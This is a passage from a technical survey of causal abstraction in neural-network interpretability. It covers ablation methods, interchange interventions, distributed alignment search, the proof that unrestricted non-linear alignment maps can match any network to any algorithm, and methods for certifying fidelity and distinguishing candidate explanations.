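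A valid abstraction predicts the effects of actions correctly if the low-level model does and we have already settled which actions count as low-level interventions. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that we can settle this without a further model. To decide whether a drug counts as raising total cholesterol, we ask whether it counts as raising LDL or HDL. To decide whether it counts as raising LDL, we would presumably need a model of what determines a person's LDL level, with its own ω, and then a model below that one. Baumgartner's regress for Woodward's definition has the same form.

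Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction "rests on an infinite regress". This seems too strong, because the definitions do not require the low-level interpretation to come from another model. Researchers can stop at any level by applying an interpretation directly to the variables there, as Jørgensen and colleagues recommend. The single-node and perfect-only interpretations need only the model at that level and the distribution each action produces, and the simplest-action interpretation also needs a measure of complexity. Their argument shows that an abstraction can carry an interpretation from one level to the next but cannot provide the first one. If it is unclear which actions count as interventions on neurons, a chain of abstractions from neurons to brain regions to behaviour will not make it clear which actions count as interventions at the higher levels.

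### The exception for neural networks

Jørgensen and colleagues accept that the regress can stop in an artificial neural network. Engineers build a network to be a causal model, in which the connections form the graph and each neuron's formula is its mechanism. Overwriting a neuron's activation, the number it passes on, replaces that neuron's formula with a constant and leaves the others unchanged, so the intervention seems unambiguous.

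Jørgensen and colleagues think researchers can even use the circular interpretation at this level. Under that interpretation, experiments cannot show which causal model is right, but researchers already know it from the network's design. Jørgensen and colleagues consider this case unusual and think most applications have no level at which interventions are unambiguous.

The exception covers neurons, but researchers usually want to draw conclusions about higher-level features, such as whether a sentence is negative. Suppose X in the digits example is the activation of one neuron. Setting it to 1 is a precise operation on the network, but people could still disagree about whether this intervenes on the second digit.

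Access to the network does make a better experiment possible. A researcher can set the second digit to 0 and keep the first digit that the network computed:

| Normal activation | Normal digits | Activation after the change | Digits after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00 | 1 | 00 |
| 2 | 01 | 1 | 00 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 10 |

The first digit is still 0 or 1 equally often, as the high-level model predicts. This operation is an interventional, since the new activation depends on the old one. But the researcher can only carry it out after deciding that these two digits are the right variables, which the network's design does not determine.

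A forum post, *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, argues that this decision is always subjective and that people must make it before causal inference can begin. Even if this is overstated, a poor choice can seriously distort the analysis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any algorithm counts as an abstraction of any network if researchers may match their states without limits. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes features that pass tests of causal abstraction although the network does not really implement them. In both cases, the interventions on individual neurons are clear, and the problem is how researchers group and label what they change.

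The exception also does not settle the earlier question of whether retraining a language model changes only its honesty, even though a researcher can list every formula the retraining changed.

### Two inputs that are always equal

Another forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, describes an abstraction that seems to misidentify the cause, even though everyone agrees about the low-level graph and how to intervene on it. The low-level model has two binary inputs. An internal variable copies the first input, and the output copies the internal variable. The second input has no effect on the output. The post considers only the cases where the two inputs are equal.

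The high-level model is a chain of three variables, in which the second copies the first and the third copies the second. The post matches the start of the chain with the second input, the middle with the internal variable, and the end with the output. Matching the start with the first input instead would be a faithful description.

The post tests the abstraction by comparing the two models when nobody intervenes and when somebody sets the internal variable. The table lists the values of the second input, the internal variable and the output, in that order. The last row uses inputs that the test excludes.

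| Inputs | Intervention | Low-level result | High-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | None | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 1 | None | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0 and 0 | Set the internal variable to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1 and 1 | Set the internal variable to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 0 | None | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The chain passes every permitted test, although it suggests that the second input causes the output. The post's author thinks that similar definitions, including one by Geiger and colleagues, have the same problem, and that it will not be easy to fix.

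The author argues that mechanistic interpretability should explain how a network computes its answers as well as which answers it gives. The author says this in reply to the objection that the chain is a good abstraction for the inputs it is meant to cover, since the two models always agree there. Someone who discovers that a network adds its inputs can predict its output for numbers nobody has tried, whereas relying on the chain leads to a wrong prediction when the inputs differ.

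A commenter on the post points out that no test on a limited set of inputs can guarantee anything about other inputs. For any abstraction that passes, one can construct another low-level model that behaves identically on the tested inputs but differently on a new one. The author agrees and finds this unsurprising, but says the puzzle is mainly that the chain misdescribes the mechanism even for the tested inputs.

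One commenter defends explanations that hold only for some inputs. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work for nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on adversarial examples, and it is still useful to explain the typical behaviour. The commenter suggests that such an explanation should state its conditions, which here would be that the two inputs are equal. The author replies that this condition would make the chain's predictions correct without making the chain a good explanation of the mechanism.

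Stating the condition does not identify the cause, as the post correctly argues. When the inputs are always equal, "the value of the first input" and "the value of the second input" are the same function, so a test that uses only those inputs cannot distinguish between them. But the mathematics therefore does not single out the second input either. The mistake is in the label, and "the value that both inputs share" would have been accurate. The post's footnote allows readers to treat the two inputs as a single variable, which amounts to the same thing.

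To find out which input matters, a researcher has to change one without the other. If both inputs are 0 and the researcher sets only the second to 1, the chain predicts an output of 1, but the output stays at 0. This experiment can be run on a neural network even if unequal inputs never occur in normal use. In this small example, the puzzle is another case of a model that passes because the list of allowed interventions is too short. The puzzle is harder to solve in a large network, where researchers may not know which inputs vary together.

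*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan et al., 2026) presents a method that could help researchers state the conditions under which an explanation holds. The method tests an explanation on pairs of inputs by running the network on one input with part of the network set to the value it takes on the other. It uses the results to separate the inputs where the explanation works from those where it fails. But if every input in the data had two equal parts, all such tests on the internal variable would succeed, so the method would not detect any problem with the chain.

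## What counts as an intervention inside a neural network?

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small neural network as the causal model

H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂),

where X is the input, H₁ and H₂ are the activations of two hidden layers, and Y is the output. Only the input comes from outside the model, and nothing inside the network is random. A researcher can therefore run the same input twice, once normally and once with a change, and attribute any difference in the output to the change.

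The variables need not be single neurons. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have attention heads that carry information from one word to another, and researchers often treat the whole output of a head as one variable. After choosing which variable to change, researchers still have to choose what to change it to.

### What replaces an activation

Researchers often remove part of a network to see what stops working, which they call ablation, much as neuroscientists study brain lesions. A network can't run with a number missing, so researchers have to put another in its place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists the main options and traces them to papers from 2022 to 2024. Suppose a neuron has the value 7 on the current input, 2 on another input, and 5 on average. The table also includes steering and replacing a formula, which researchers use for other purposes.

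| Operation | What happens to the neuron | New value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | It becomes 0 | 0 | Hard |
| Mean ablation | It takes its average over some set of inputs | 5 | Hard |
| Optimal ablation | It takes the constant that harms performance least | Varies | Hard |
| Resample ablation or activation patching | It takes its value from another input | 2 | Hard, once the other input is chosen |
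| Noising | It gains a random amount | 7 + noise | Interventional |
| Steering | It gains a fixed amount, say 3 | 10 | Interventional |
| Formula replacement | A new formula computes it from earlier activations | Varies | Soft |

Resampling becomes a stochastic intervention if the researcher draws the other input at random. Steering usually adds a vector to a layer, for example to make a language model refuse more requests. Like the income supplement described earlier, steering is an interventional because the new value depends on what the old mechanism produced.

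The hard interventions in the table test different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current input. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. A neuron that equals 5 on every input carries no information about the input, so mean ablation and patching leave it unchanged. Zeroing it could still break the network if later layers rely on that 5.

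Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. Suppose head A feeds heads B and C, and we want to study only the path from A to B. We compute the value B would have if A had its value from another input and everything else feeding B stayed the same. We then set B to that value, while C still receives A's original output. For one pair of inputs, this last step is a hard intervention on B. As a rule for all inputs, path patching keeps B's formula and replaces one of the values that go into it, so it is an interventional. Geiger and colleagues describe circuit analysis in the same way. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is supposed to be enough for some behaviour, and researchers test it by feeding fixed values through all the other connections.

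### An interchange intervention step by step

Ablation can show that a network uses a component, but not what the component represents. To learn what it represents, researchers compare the network with an algorithm. An example from Geiger and colleagues uses two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False if only one pair matches. The obvious algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second pair matches, and an output that is True when the two variables are equal.

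Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand that solves the task in this way. In a simplified version, a triangle is 1, a square is 2 and a pentagon is 3. If the four shapes are a, b, c and d, the hidden neurons are

n₁ = max(a − b, 0), n₂ = max(b − a, 0),

n₃ = max(c − d, 0), n₄ = max(d − c, 0).

The sum p = n₁ + n₂ is 0 when the first pair matches, and q = n₃ + n₄ is 0 when the second does. The network then computes

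score = |p − q| − 0.9 × (p + q),

which is positive only when exactly one pair matches. It answers False if the score is positive and True otherwise.

To test whether n₁ and n₂ together store the algorithm's first variable:

1. Run the network on a "source" input, such as square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Record n₁ and n₂, which are 1 and 0.
2. Run it on a "base" input, such as triangle, triangle, triangle, square, but overwrite n₁ and n₂ with the recorded values.
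3. Run the algorithm on the base input, with its first variable set to the value it has on the source input, "no match".
4. Compare the two outputs.

| | n₁, n₂ | n₃, n₄ | Score | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.1 | False | False |
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.1 | False | False |
| Base with n₁ and n₂ from source | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −1.8 | True | True |

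The answer to both inputs is False, but the combination gives True because neither pair matches. If n₁ and n₂ had stored only the final answer, overwriting them would have given False.

The alignment maps the activations that the network produces on an input to the value that the algorithm computes for that input, so the researcher never has to decide in advance which activations mean "no match". The alignment fails if two inputs produce the same activations but the algorithm computes different values for them.

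Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. The 81 possible inputs give 81² = 6,561 combinations of base and source for each of the two variables. Setting both variables, each from its own source, gives another 531,441. The hand-built network passes every test. When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

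Suppose we had matched the first variable with n₁ alone. This neuron is 0 whenever the second shape has the larger number, even though the shapes don't match. The accuracy over all 6,561 combinations is 2/3, but swapping a neuron that does nothing would give 5/9, because the base and source often agree about the first pair. An intermediate accuracy is hard to interpret without this kind of baseline.

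### Rotating the activations before swapping

A trained network may not keep each quantity in neurons of its own. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs 1 only if its two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, are both 1. Its hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂.

The output is 1 if 1.28y₁ + 0.60y₂ equals 2, up to rounding, which happens only when both inputs are 1.

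Suppose the algorithm has one variable that copies x₁ and another that copies x₂, the base input is (0, 1), and the source input is (1, 0). Setting the copy of x₁ to its source value makes both copies 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. But no swap of neurons in the network has this result. Swapping y₁ makes the weighted sum 1.77, swapping y₂ makes it 0.23, and swapping both reproduces the source, for which the sum is 1. The output is 0 in all three cases, although the network does store x₁.

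Distributed alignment search solves this by rotating the base and source activations, swapping some of the new coordinates, and rotating the result back before the network continues. In this example, a rotation by 20 degrees in the opposite direction recovers x₁ and x₂. The table shows what happens to each base input when the source has x₁ = 1.

| Base input | Neurons before | New coordinates after the swap | Neurons after |
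|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 |
| 0, 1 | 0.34, 0.94 | 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 |
| 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 | 1, 0 | 0.94, −0.34 |
| 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 | 1, 1 | 1.28, 0.60 |

In the second row the network now outputs 1, as the algorithm does. A hard intervention on a neuron would give it the same value in every row, but both neurons still vary with the base input, so the operation is an interventional on the neurons. In the new coordinates, the first coordinate is 1 in every row and the second keeps its old value, so the same operation is the hard intervention do(first coordinate = 1).

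We can also write the operation without the rotated coordinates. If h is the base activation, s the source activation, and r the direction that stores x₁, here (0.94, −0.34), the new activation is

h + (r·s − r·h) r.

The product r·h measures how much of the direction r is in the activation h. The formula replaces that amount with the amount from s and leaves the part of h at right angles to r unchanged.

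In practice nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so a computer searches for it. The search adjusts the rotation, keeping the network and the algorithm fixed, until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's as often as possible. A researcher normally has to choose how many coordinates to swap, though Li and colleagues mention a variant, boundless distributed alignment search, that learns the number too. Geiger and colleagues report that the method finds such a rotation for a network trained on the shapes task, even though the network's weights alone show no sign of the algorithm.

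### Does the choice of operation change the findings?

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value, since there is no reason to expect a component's neutral state to be 0. Several recent papers have repeated their experiments with a different replacement to see whether the choice matters.

The choice of intervention often changes the size of an effect but not the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses three methods to ablate the 0.1% of neurons in the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that contribute most to language tasks.

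| Ablation of the language neurons | Fall in accuracy on language tasks (points) | Fall on other tasks (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (values from a contrasting input) | 19.6 | 0.4 | 49 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Mean | 6.2 | 0.6 | 10 |

Results from all three methods support the claim that these neurons specialise in language, but the estimates of how much vary widely. The constant that does the most damage can also differ between groups of neurons. For a different group in the same study, mean ablation lowered performance by 8.0 points and zero ablation by 6.2.

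In other cases the choice makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter most for a set of school maths problems. Performance fell by 40.6 with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, and each figure varied by about 6 between random samples of the problems.

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when to expect such agreement. It ablates the units that respond most to grammar in seven models and correlates the damage from zeroing with the damage from mean ablation. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five of the models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the average activations were around 0.0001 or smaller, so zeroing and mean ablation were almost the same operation, whereas in GPT-2 the averages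 were often well away from 0. A high correlation between two ablation methods is therefore weak evidence of robustness if both set the units to nearly the same values.

A similar pattern appears when researchers damage a network's weights, which changes its mechanisms instead of setting its activations. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), replacing weights with the average of the whole matrix had almost the same effect as replacing them with 0, because that average was close to 0. Using the average of each row or column produced more variable text.

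The choice of ablation can change a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracts circuits from different bands of inputs and tests whether each works best on its own band, which would suggest that the network has specialised circuits. With resample ablation, circuits had a small but statistically significant advantage on their own bands in every model (p ≤ 0.028). With mean ablation, the advantage was not significant in any model (p between 0.09 and 0.21), and with zero ablation it disappeared. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

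The result for zero ablation is weak evidence for this, because accuracy in the larger models fell to 0.5% or less, which left almost nothing to compare. But the same models kept 35–90% of their accuracy when the researchers zeroed whole components instead of individual connections. Mean ablation is the better test. Its p-value of 0.09 doesn't rule out an advantage, but a finding that appears under only one operation needs more support.

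Two tests that use the same operation can also disagree. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) studies how language models adapt to languages with little training data. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it compares a proposed circuit with a set of heads that scored as almost irrelevant under its method. When the researchers zeroed everything outside the chosen set, the almost irrelevant heads scored 69.9 for faithfulness and the circuit scored 64.0. When they zeroed the set itself, zeroing the circuit caused more damage, 16.0 against 5.6. The paper suggests that a set of heads can score well on the first test because zeroing the others removes interference.

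These differences matter more when ablation helps define what algorithm a network runs. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ablate components outside a circuit and treat each altered network as another implementation of the same algorithm. They then compare the internal states of these networks to decide whether two models run the same algorithm. That seems reasonable if everyone agrees on which components are outside the circuit, but which components those are may depend on the operation researchers used to find the circuit.

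### An accuracy relative to a set of interventions

Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so it depends on which interventions are included. Asiaee proposes that anyone making a claim about fidelity specify a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. Fidelity is then 1 minus the average disagreement over both.

His first experiment uses a network that recognises handwritten digits. He reduces its second hidden layer from 512 units to 256 in several ways and tests each simplified network against the original. Each test runs both networks on one image, with some of the retained units set to their values on another image, and checks whether the networks predict the same digit. Each retained unit has the same probability of being changed.

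| How the layer is simplified | Fidelity at swap probability 0.1 | Fidelity at swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merging neurons with fitted formulas | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Keeping the neurons that vary most | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Keeping neurons at random | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A test swaps about 26 of the 256 units at a probability of 0.1, and about 128 at 0.5. The same simplified network can therefore look almost perfect or little more than half right, depending on the interventions. Neither figure is the true fidelity. A researcher who expects only small changes might care more about the result at 0.1, but reporting it without the swap probability would be misleading.

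Even with the interventions settled, a researcher can only run some of them. To estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, it is enough to run

n ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

randomly chosen tests. This guarantee assumes that the researcher fixes the number in advance. In practice people look at the results as they come in and may stop when the score looks good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. A version that takes advantage of low variation in the results needed 93 tests to certify that the first network in the table has a fidelity of at least 0.90 at the lower swap probability. A simpler version needed 1,219.

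Researchers may also want to look for failures by running more of the interventions that seem likely to cause them. This would normally bias the average, so Asiaee corrects for it by weighting each result by the intervention's probability under the stated distribution, divided by the probability with which the researcher chose it.

None of this shows that the stated interventions are the right ones, or that the simplified model has the same causal structure as the network. Asiaee acknowledges this, and describes the method as solving an estimation problem rather than an identification problem.

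### Where an interpretation holds

An average over inputs can also hide a pattern. To look for one, Li and colleagues connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then search for groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected.

One of their examples is a small GPT-2 model trained to compute "(P and Q) or R", where P, Q and R are simple comparisons. They matched the final answer with a location partway through the network and got an accuracy of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "P and Q" is true. When it is false, the answer always equals R, which suggests that the location stores only R.

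A calculation supports this. If the location stores R, a swap gives the wrong answer only when R is false in the source and the two inputs differ on "P and Q". If P, Q and R are independent and each true half the time, this happens with probability ½ × (2 × ¼ × ¾) = 3/16. The expected accuracy is therefore 13/16, or about 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues found. They then added "P and Q" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure. This showed that the network computes "(P and Q) or R" and not the equivalent "(P or R) and (Q or R)".

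In a second example, the model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct is given ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who filled a cup. The hypothesis is that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and then looks up the name there. The hypothesis worked well when the statement was one of the first three or the last, but not for the six in between. Restricting it to the four positions where it worked gave an accuracy of 90%.

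The third example, in which Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that stores the language spoken in a city, needs more caution. Overall accuracy was only 14.3%, but it was around 98% within a group of mostly English-speaking cities and within a group of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. When two cities share a language, however, swapping the language should leave the answer unchanged, so a swap that did nothing would also score well. The 98% is therefore poor evidence that the method found where the model stores language, even for those cities. Li and colleagues similarly conclude that the representation separates a few large language groups without capturing language in general.

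### What each kind of experiment supports

Different operations also support different conclusions. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about networks by Pearl's "ladder" of association, intervention and counterfactual. They argue that evidence from one rung cannot establish a claim on a higher one.

| Experiment | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
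| Training a classifier to predict a concept from activations | The activations carry information about the concept | Whether the network uses that information |
| Ablating a circuit | This ablation changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only circuit responsible |
| Patching a set of components | Changing these components is enough to shift the output | Whether the behaviour needs them |
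| Adding a steering vector | The vector can control the behaviour | Whether the network itself represents the concept this way |

Asiaee's results for GPT-2 Small illustrate the third row. The model must complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. He runs it on a corrupted prompt, patches in the activations of some attention heads from the normal prompt, and measures how much of the normal preference for the right name returns. Patching three heads recovered 96.4% of that preference, and patching 13 recovered 97.2%. Patching alone can't show that the three heads are the whole mechanism, because restoring a late head also restores whatever earlier heads contributed to it. The earlier heads may therefore be essential even though patching them adds little.

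In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. In typical cases, researchers patched some activations and then wrote that a component "encodes" a concept, or that they had found "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues assigned common verbs to rungs of the ladder, but they acknowledge that some of these verbs may simply be conventional in the field. The result is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

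Joshi and colleagues are stricter about counterfactuals than they need to be for individual activations. They regard claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under a different intervention as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. But if a network has no internal randomness, a researcher can rerun the prompt with one head zeroed and see whether the answer changes, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. It is much harder to check what the model would have done if it had "regarded the request as harmless", because the researcher first has to decide which activations that would change.

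## How freely may a network's states be matched to an algorithm's variables?

To test whether a network uses a variable such as "the first pair matches", a researcher has to decide which change to the activations counts as changing that variable. This depends on an alignment map, an invertible function that expresses a layer's state in new coordinates. The researcher matches some of these coordinates with the algorithm's variables. To intervene, the researcher swaps the matched coordinates and maps the result back to activations, as in distributed alignment search.

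Each type of map goes with an assumption about how networks store information:

- If the map leaves the activations as they are, each variable must have neurons of its own, as in constructive abstraction.
- A linear map, such as a rotation, allows a variable to occupy a direction that runs across many neurons.
- A non-linear map allows a variable to occupy a curve or a far more irregular pattern.

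The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map from a network's states to an algorithm's variables to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that without linearity or a similar restriction on the map, passing the test for causal abstraction gives almost no information about how a network works.

### A map that can match anything

The theorem concerns a network and an algorithm for the same task. It shows that some alignment map makes the network pass every interchange intervention test for that algorithm, including tests that change several variables at once, if five conditions hold:

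1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some state that leads the network to give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a coordinate of its own, in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
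5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition if rounding is ignored. It also reports ten checks of 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, none of which found two inputs with the same state. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, though this seems to be rare in practice.

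According to the paper's summary, any network can be mapped to any algorithm. The theorem is narrower, because its fifth condition requires the algorithm to give the same answers as the network. With an unrestricted map, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers, so it provides no information beyond what checking the network's ordinary outputs would provide.

To illustrate the construction, suppose a network receives two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Its hidden layer has two neurons. The first, h₁, equals the correct output. The second, h₂, encodes the input as 1 for (0, 0), 2 for (0, 1), 3 for (1, 0) and 4 for (1, 1). The network ignores h₂ and outputs 1 if h₁ is above 0.5.

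The algorithm has a variable V that copies x₁, and it outputs 1 if V and x₂ are both 1. This is a poor description of the hidden layer, since the network has already finished the calculation and makes no further use of x₁. We can still build a map under which the network passes:

1. Give each state that occurs two new coordinates, u and w, which each identify the input on their own. Here both can equal h₂. Match u with V, so that 1 and 2 mean V = 0, and 3 and 4 mean V = 1.
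2. Swap u between two different inputs. This gives a combination that no input produces, such as u = 3 and w = 2.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer, and let the map send the combination back to some unused activations that make the network give that answer.

| Base input | Source input | u, w after the swap | Algorithm's answer | Activations chosen for h₁, h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 1 | 1, 5 |
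| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 0 | 0, 6 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 1 | 1, 7 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 4 | 0 | 0, 8 |

The other eight swaps between different inputs work in the same way. The network passes every test because the map contains a list of the right answers. If the set of inputs is countable, so is the set of combinations that swaps can produce. Each answer has uncountably many possible states, so the map never runs out of unused activations. In a deeper network, the proof repeats the procedure layer by layer.

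No linear map could do this. Swapping both coordinates only reproduces the source, so we have to swap one. If the source is (1, 0), h₂ is 3, and the source's hidden state differs from those of the bases (0, 0) and (0, 1) only in h₂, by 2 and 1 respectively. Under a linear map, the swap would therefore change h₁ twice as much for (0, 0) as for (0, 1). But the algorithm's answer has to stay at 0 for (0, 0) and become 1 for (0, 1).

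### Matching networks that cannot do the task

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* trains reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and compares them with linear maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. Adding layers to a reversible network makes the map more complex.

One experiment replaces the shapes in the earlier task with random vectors of four numbers. The network has three layers of 16 units and is more than 99% accurate. With linear maps, the algorithm that checks each pair separately fits much worse at the third layer than at the first two, which could suggest that the network has combined the two results by then. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fits almost perfectly at every layer, so the fit no longer gives evidence about where the network combines the results. The most complex map also reached over 80% interchange intervention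 accuracy on a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Even non-linear maps failed to match the network to an algorithm that simply copies the first vector. Accuracy stayed at around 50%, no better than guessing. A map trained on only 1,000 interventions scored over 99% on those same interventions, but one trained on 1.28 million did not exceed 55%. The researchers concluded that their map was too small to learn the complicated function that the proof describes.

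The other main experiment uses Pythia, a family of language models available at many stages of training. The models complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size, from 31 million parameters up. The maps were less accurate on the two smallest models after training, possibly because those models' states had become too similar to one another.

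The theorem does not cover these random models, since they break its fifth condition. They can still score 100% because the measure counts only answers given after a swap. A swap between two different inputs usually produces a state the network would not otherwise reach, and the map can be chosen so that this state leads to the right answer. The network's own wrong answer has to remain only when the base and source are the same input, and such pairs are rare.

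### Which limits on the map are principled?

Most researchers already use only linear maps, which blocks the construction. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) search language models for variables such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. They use only linear maps because a successful match with a non-linear one would show less. A linear map also lets them compare the size of their edits with the changes that ordinary swaps produce. These are good reasons to want features to be linear, but they aren't evidence that features are linear.

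In the Pythia experiment, the model with 410 million parameters begins to learn the task at around training step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps roughly follows its progress, whereas an eight-layer non-linear map is nearly perfect from the start. This is some evidence in favor of linear maps, because a test that measures something about the network should follow the network's progress. The researchers find this argument appealing but say they cannot make it formal. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even a linear map may do part of the task.

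On the other side, the paper cites studies which found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map can still handle the circle by swapping the whole plane that contains it, but some features may have no such plane. If a linear map fails, the network may not use the variable, or it may store the variable in a form that the map cannot capture. Restricting the maps to linear ones is principled when there is separate evidence that the feature is linear, and mainly convenient otherwise. The restriction also does not rule out every false match, since Sutter and colleagues found parasite features with linear maps too.

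Another reply is to require the match to hold on new inputs. The constructed map is an extreme case of overfitting, since it only lists answers for known inputs and is useless for any others. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but the names in them were not. When the training and test names differed, even complex maps failed on the random model with 410 million parameters. On the trained model, non-linear maps still matched perfectly and linear ones did reasonably well.

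This requirement is better justified than linearity, because people want explanations partly to predict cases they have not tried. Sutter and colleagues list Geiger and colleagues among the researchers who now stress robustness and generalisability. But the requirement is not sufficient. In the task with random vectors, practically every test input was new, and a non-linear map still reached over 80% on a random network. A map that has learned to check whether two vectors are the same can do so for vectors it has never seen. The match between network and algorithm then generalises because of the map, with little contribution from the network.

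A third proposal is to address this directly by measuring how much of the computation the map does. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are classifiers trained to read a feature from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the feature when the network does not. Researchers suggested testing how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring the length of the description it needs, but none of these settled the argument.

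Comparing maps of different complexity is still informative, because simpler maps work better as the network learns the task. As Pythia's training continues, maps with one or two layers eventually match perfectly, and linear maps come close by the end. But it is hard to decide how much complexity to allow. The number of layers in a reversible network is only one possible measure, and another might rank the maps differently. The simplest-action interpretation of interventions had the same weakness, because its results could change with the measure of simplicity.

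This last proposal has a principled aim, but any particular cut-off is a convention. It seems best to avoid a cut-off and report accuracy on new inputs for maps of increasing complexity, next to the same figures for a random network. A gap in accuracy between the trained and random networks would be better evidence than a high score alone.

### When several algorithms fit

Even with a sensible limit on the map, more than one algorithm may match a network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper, cited in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different parts of it.

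Two algorithms can both be correct if one merely leaves out part of the other. For example, one may check both pairs of vectors while the other records only the result for the first pair. Algorithms that conflict are a more serious problem. If P, Q and R each stand for whether a pair of vectors matches, the formulas "(P and Q) or (Q and R)" and "Q and (P or R)" always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. In networks trained on this task, the second formula fit better under linear maps, especially in later layers, where the accuracy of the first approached 50%. By the theorem, an unrestricted map could make either formula fit perfectly if the network met the other conditions. These results therefore support the second formula only to the extent that there are good reasons to use a linear map.

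### Choosing between 64 descriptions

Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, begin with a list of conflicting descriptions and look for interventions that would distinguish them. The input to their networks is three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. The network must classify the left digit as large or small if the pointer is small, and the right digit if the pointer is large.

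A separate part of the network reads each digit and passes on a single bit, so everyone knows where the network stores its verdict on that digit. What the bit responds to is unknown. In the images that the researchers observe, large digits are always red and small ones always green. Four rules fit these images:

| The bit responds to | Small, green | Small, red | Large, green | Large, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
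| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Colour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Either one | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle two columns never occur, so more images of the same kind cannot help. Each of the three digits has four rules, which gives 4³ = 64 candidate descriptions.

The study allows image edits, which recolour a digit or replace it with one of the other size, and internal interventions, which overwrite one of the three bits. An intervention can combine several of these changes, up to a limit the researchers set. Their method finds the smallest set of changes for which the remaining candidates predict different answers, makes those changes, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong answer. It repeats this until the remaining candidates predict the same answer for every allowed intervention.

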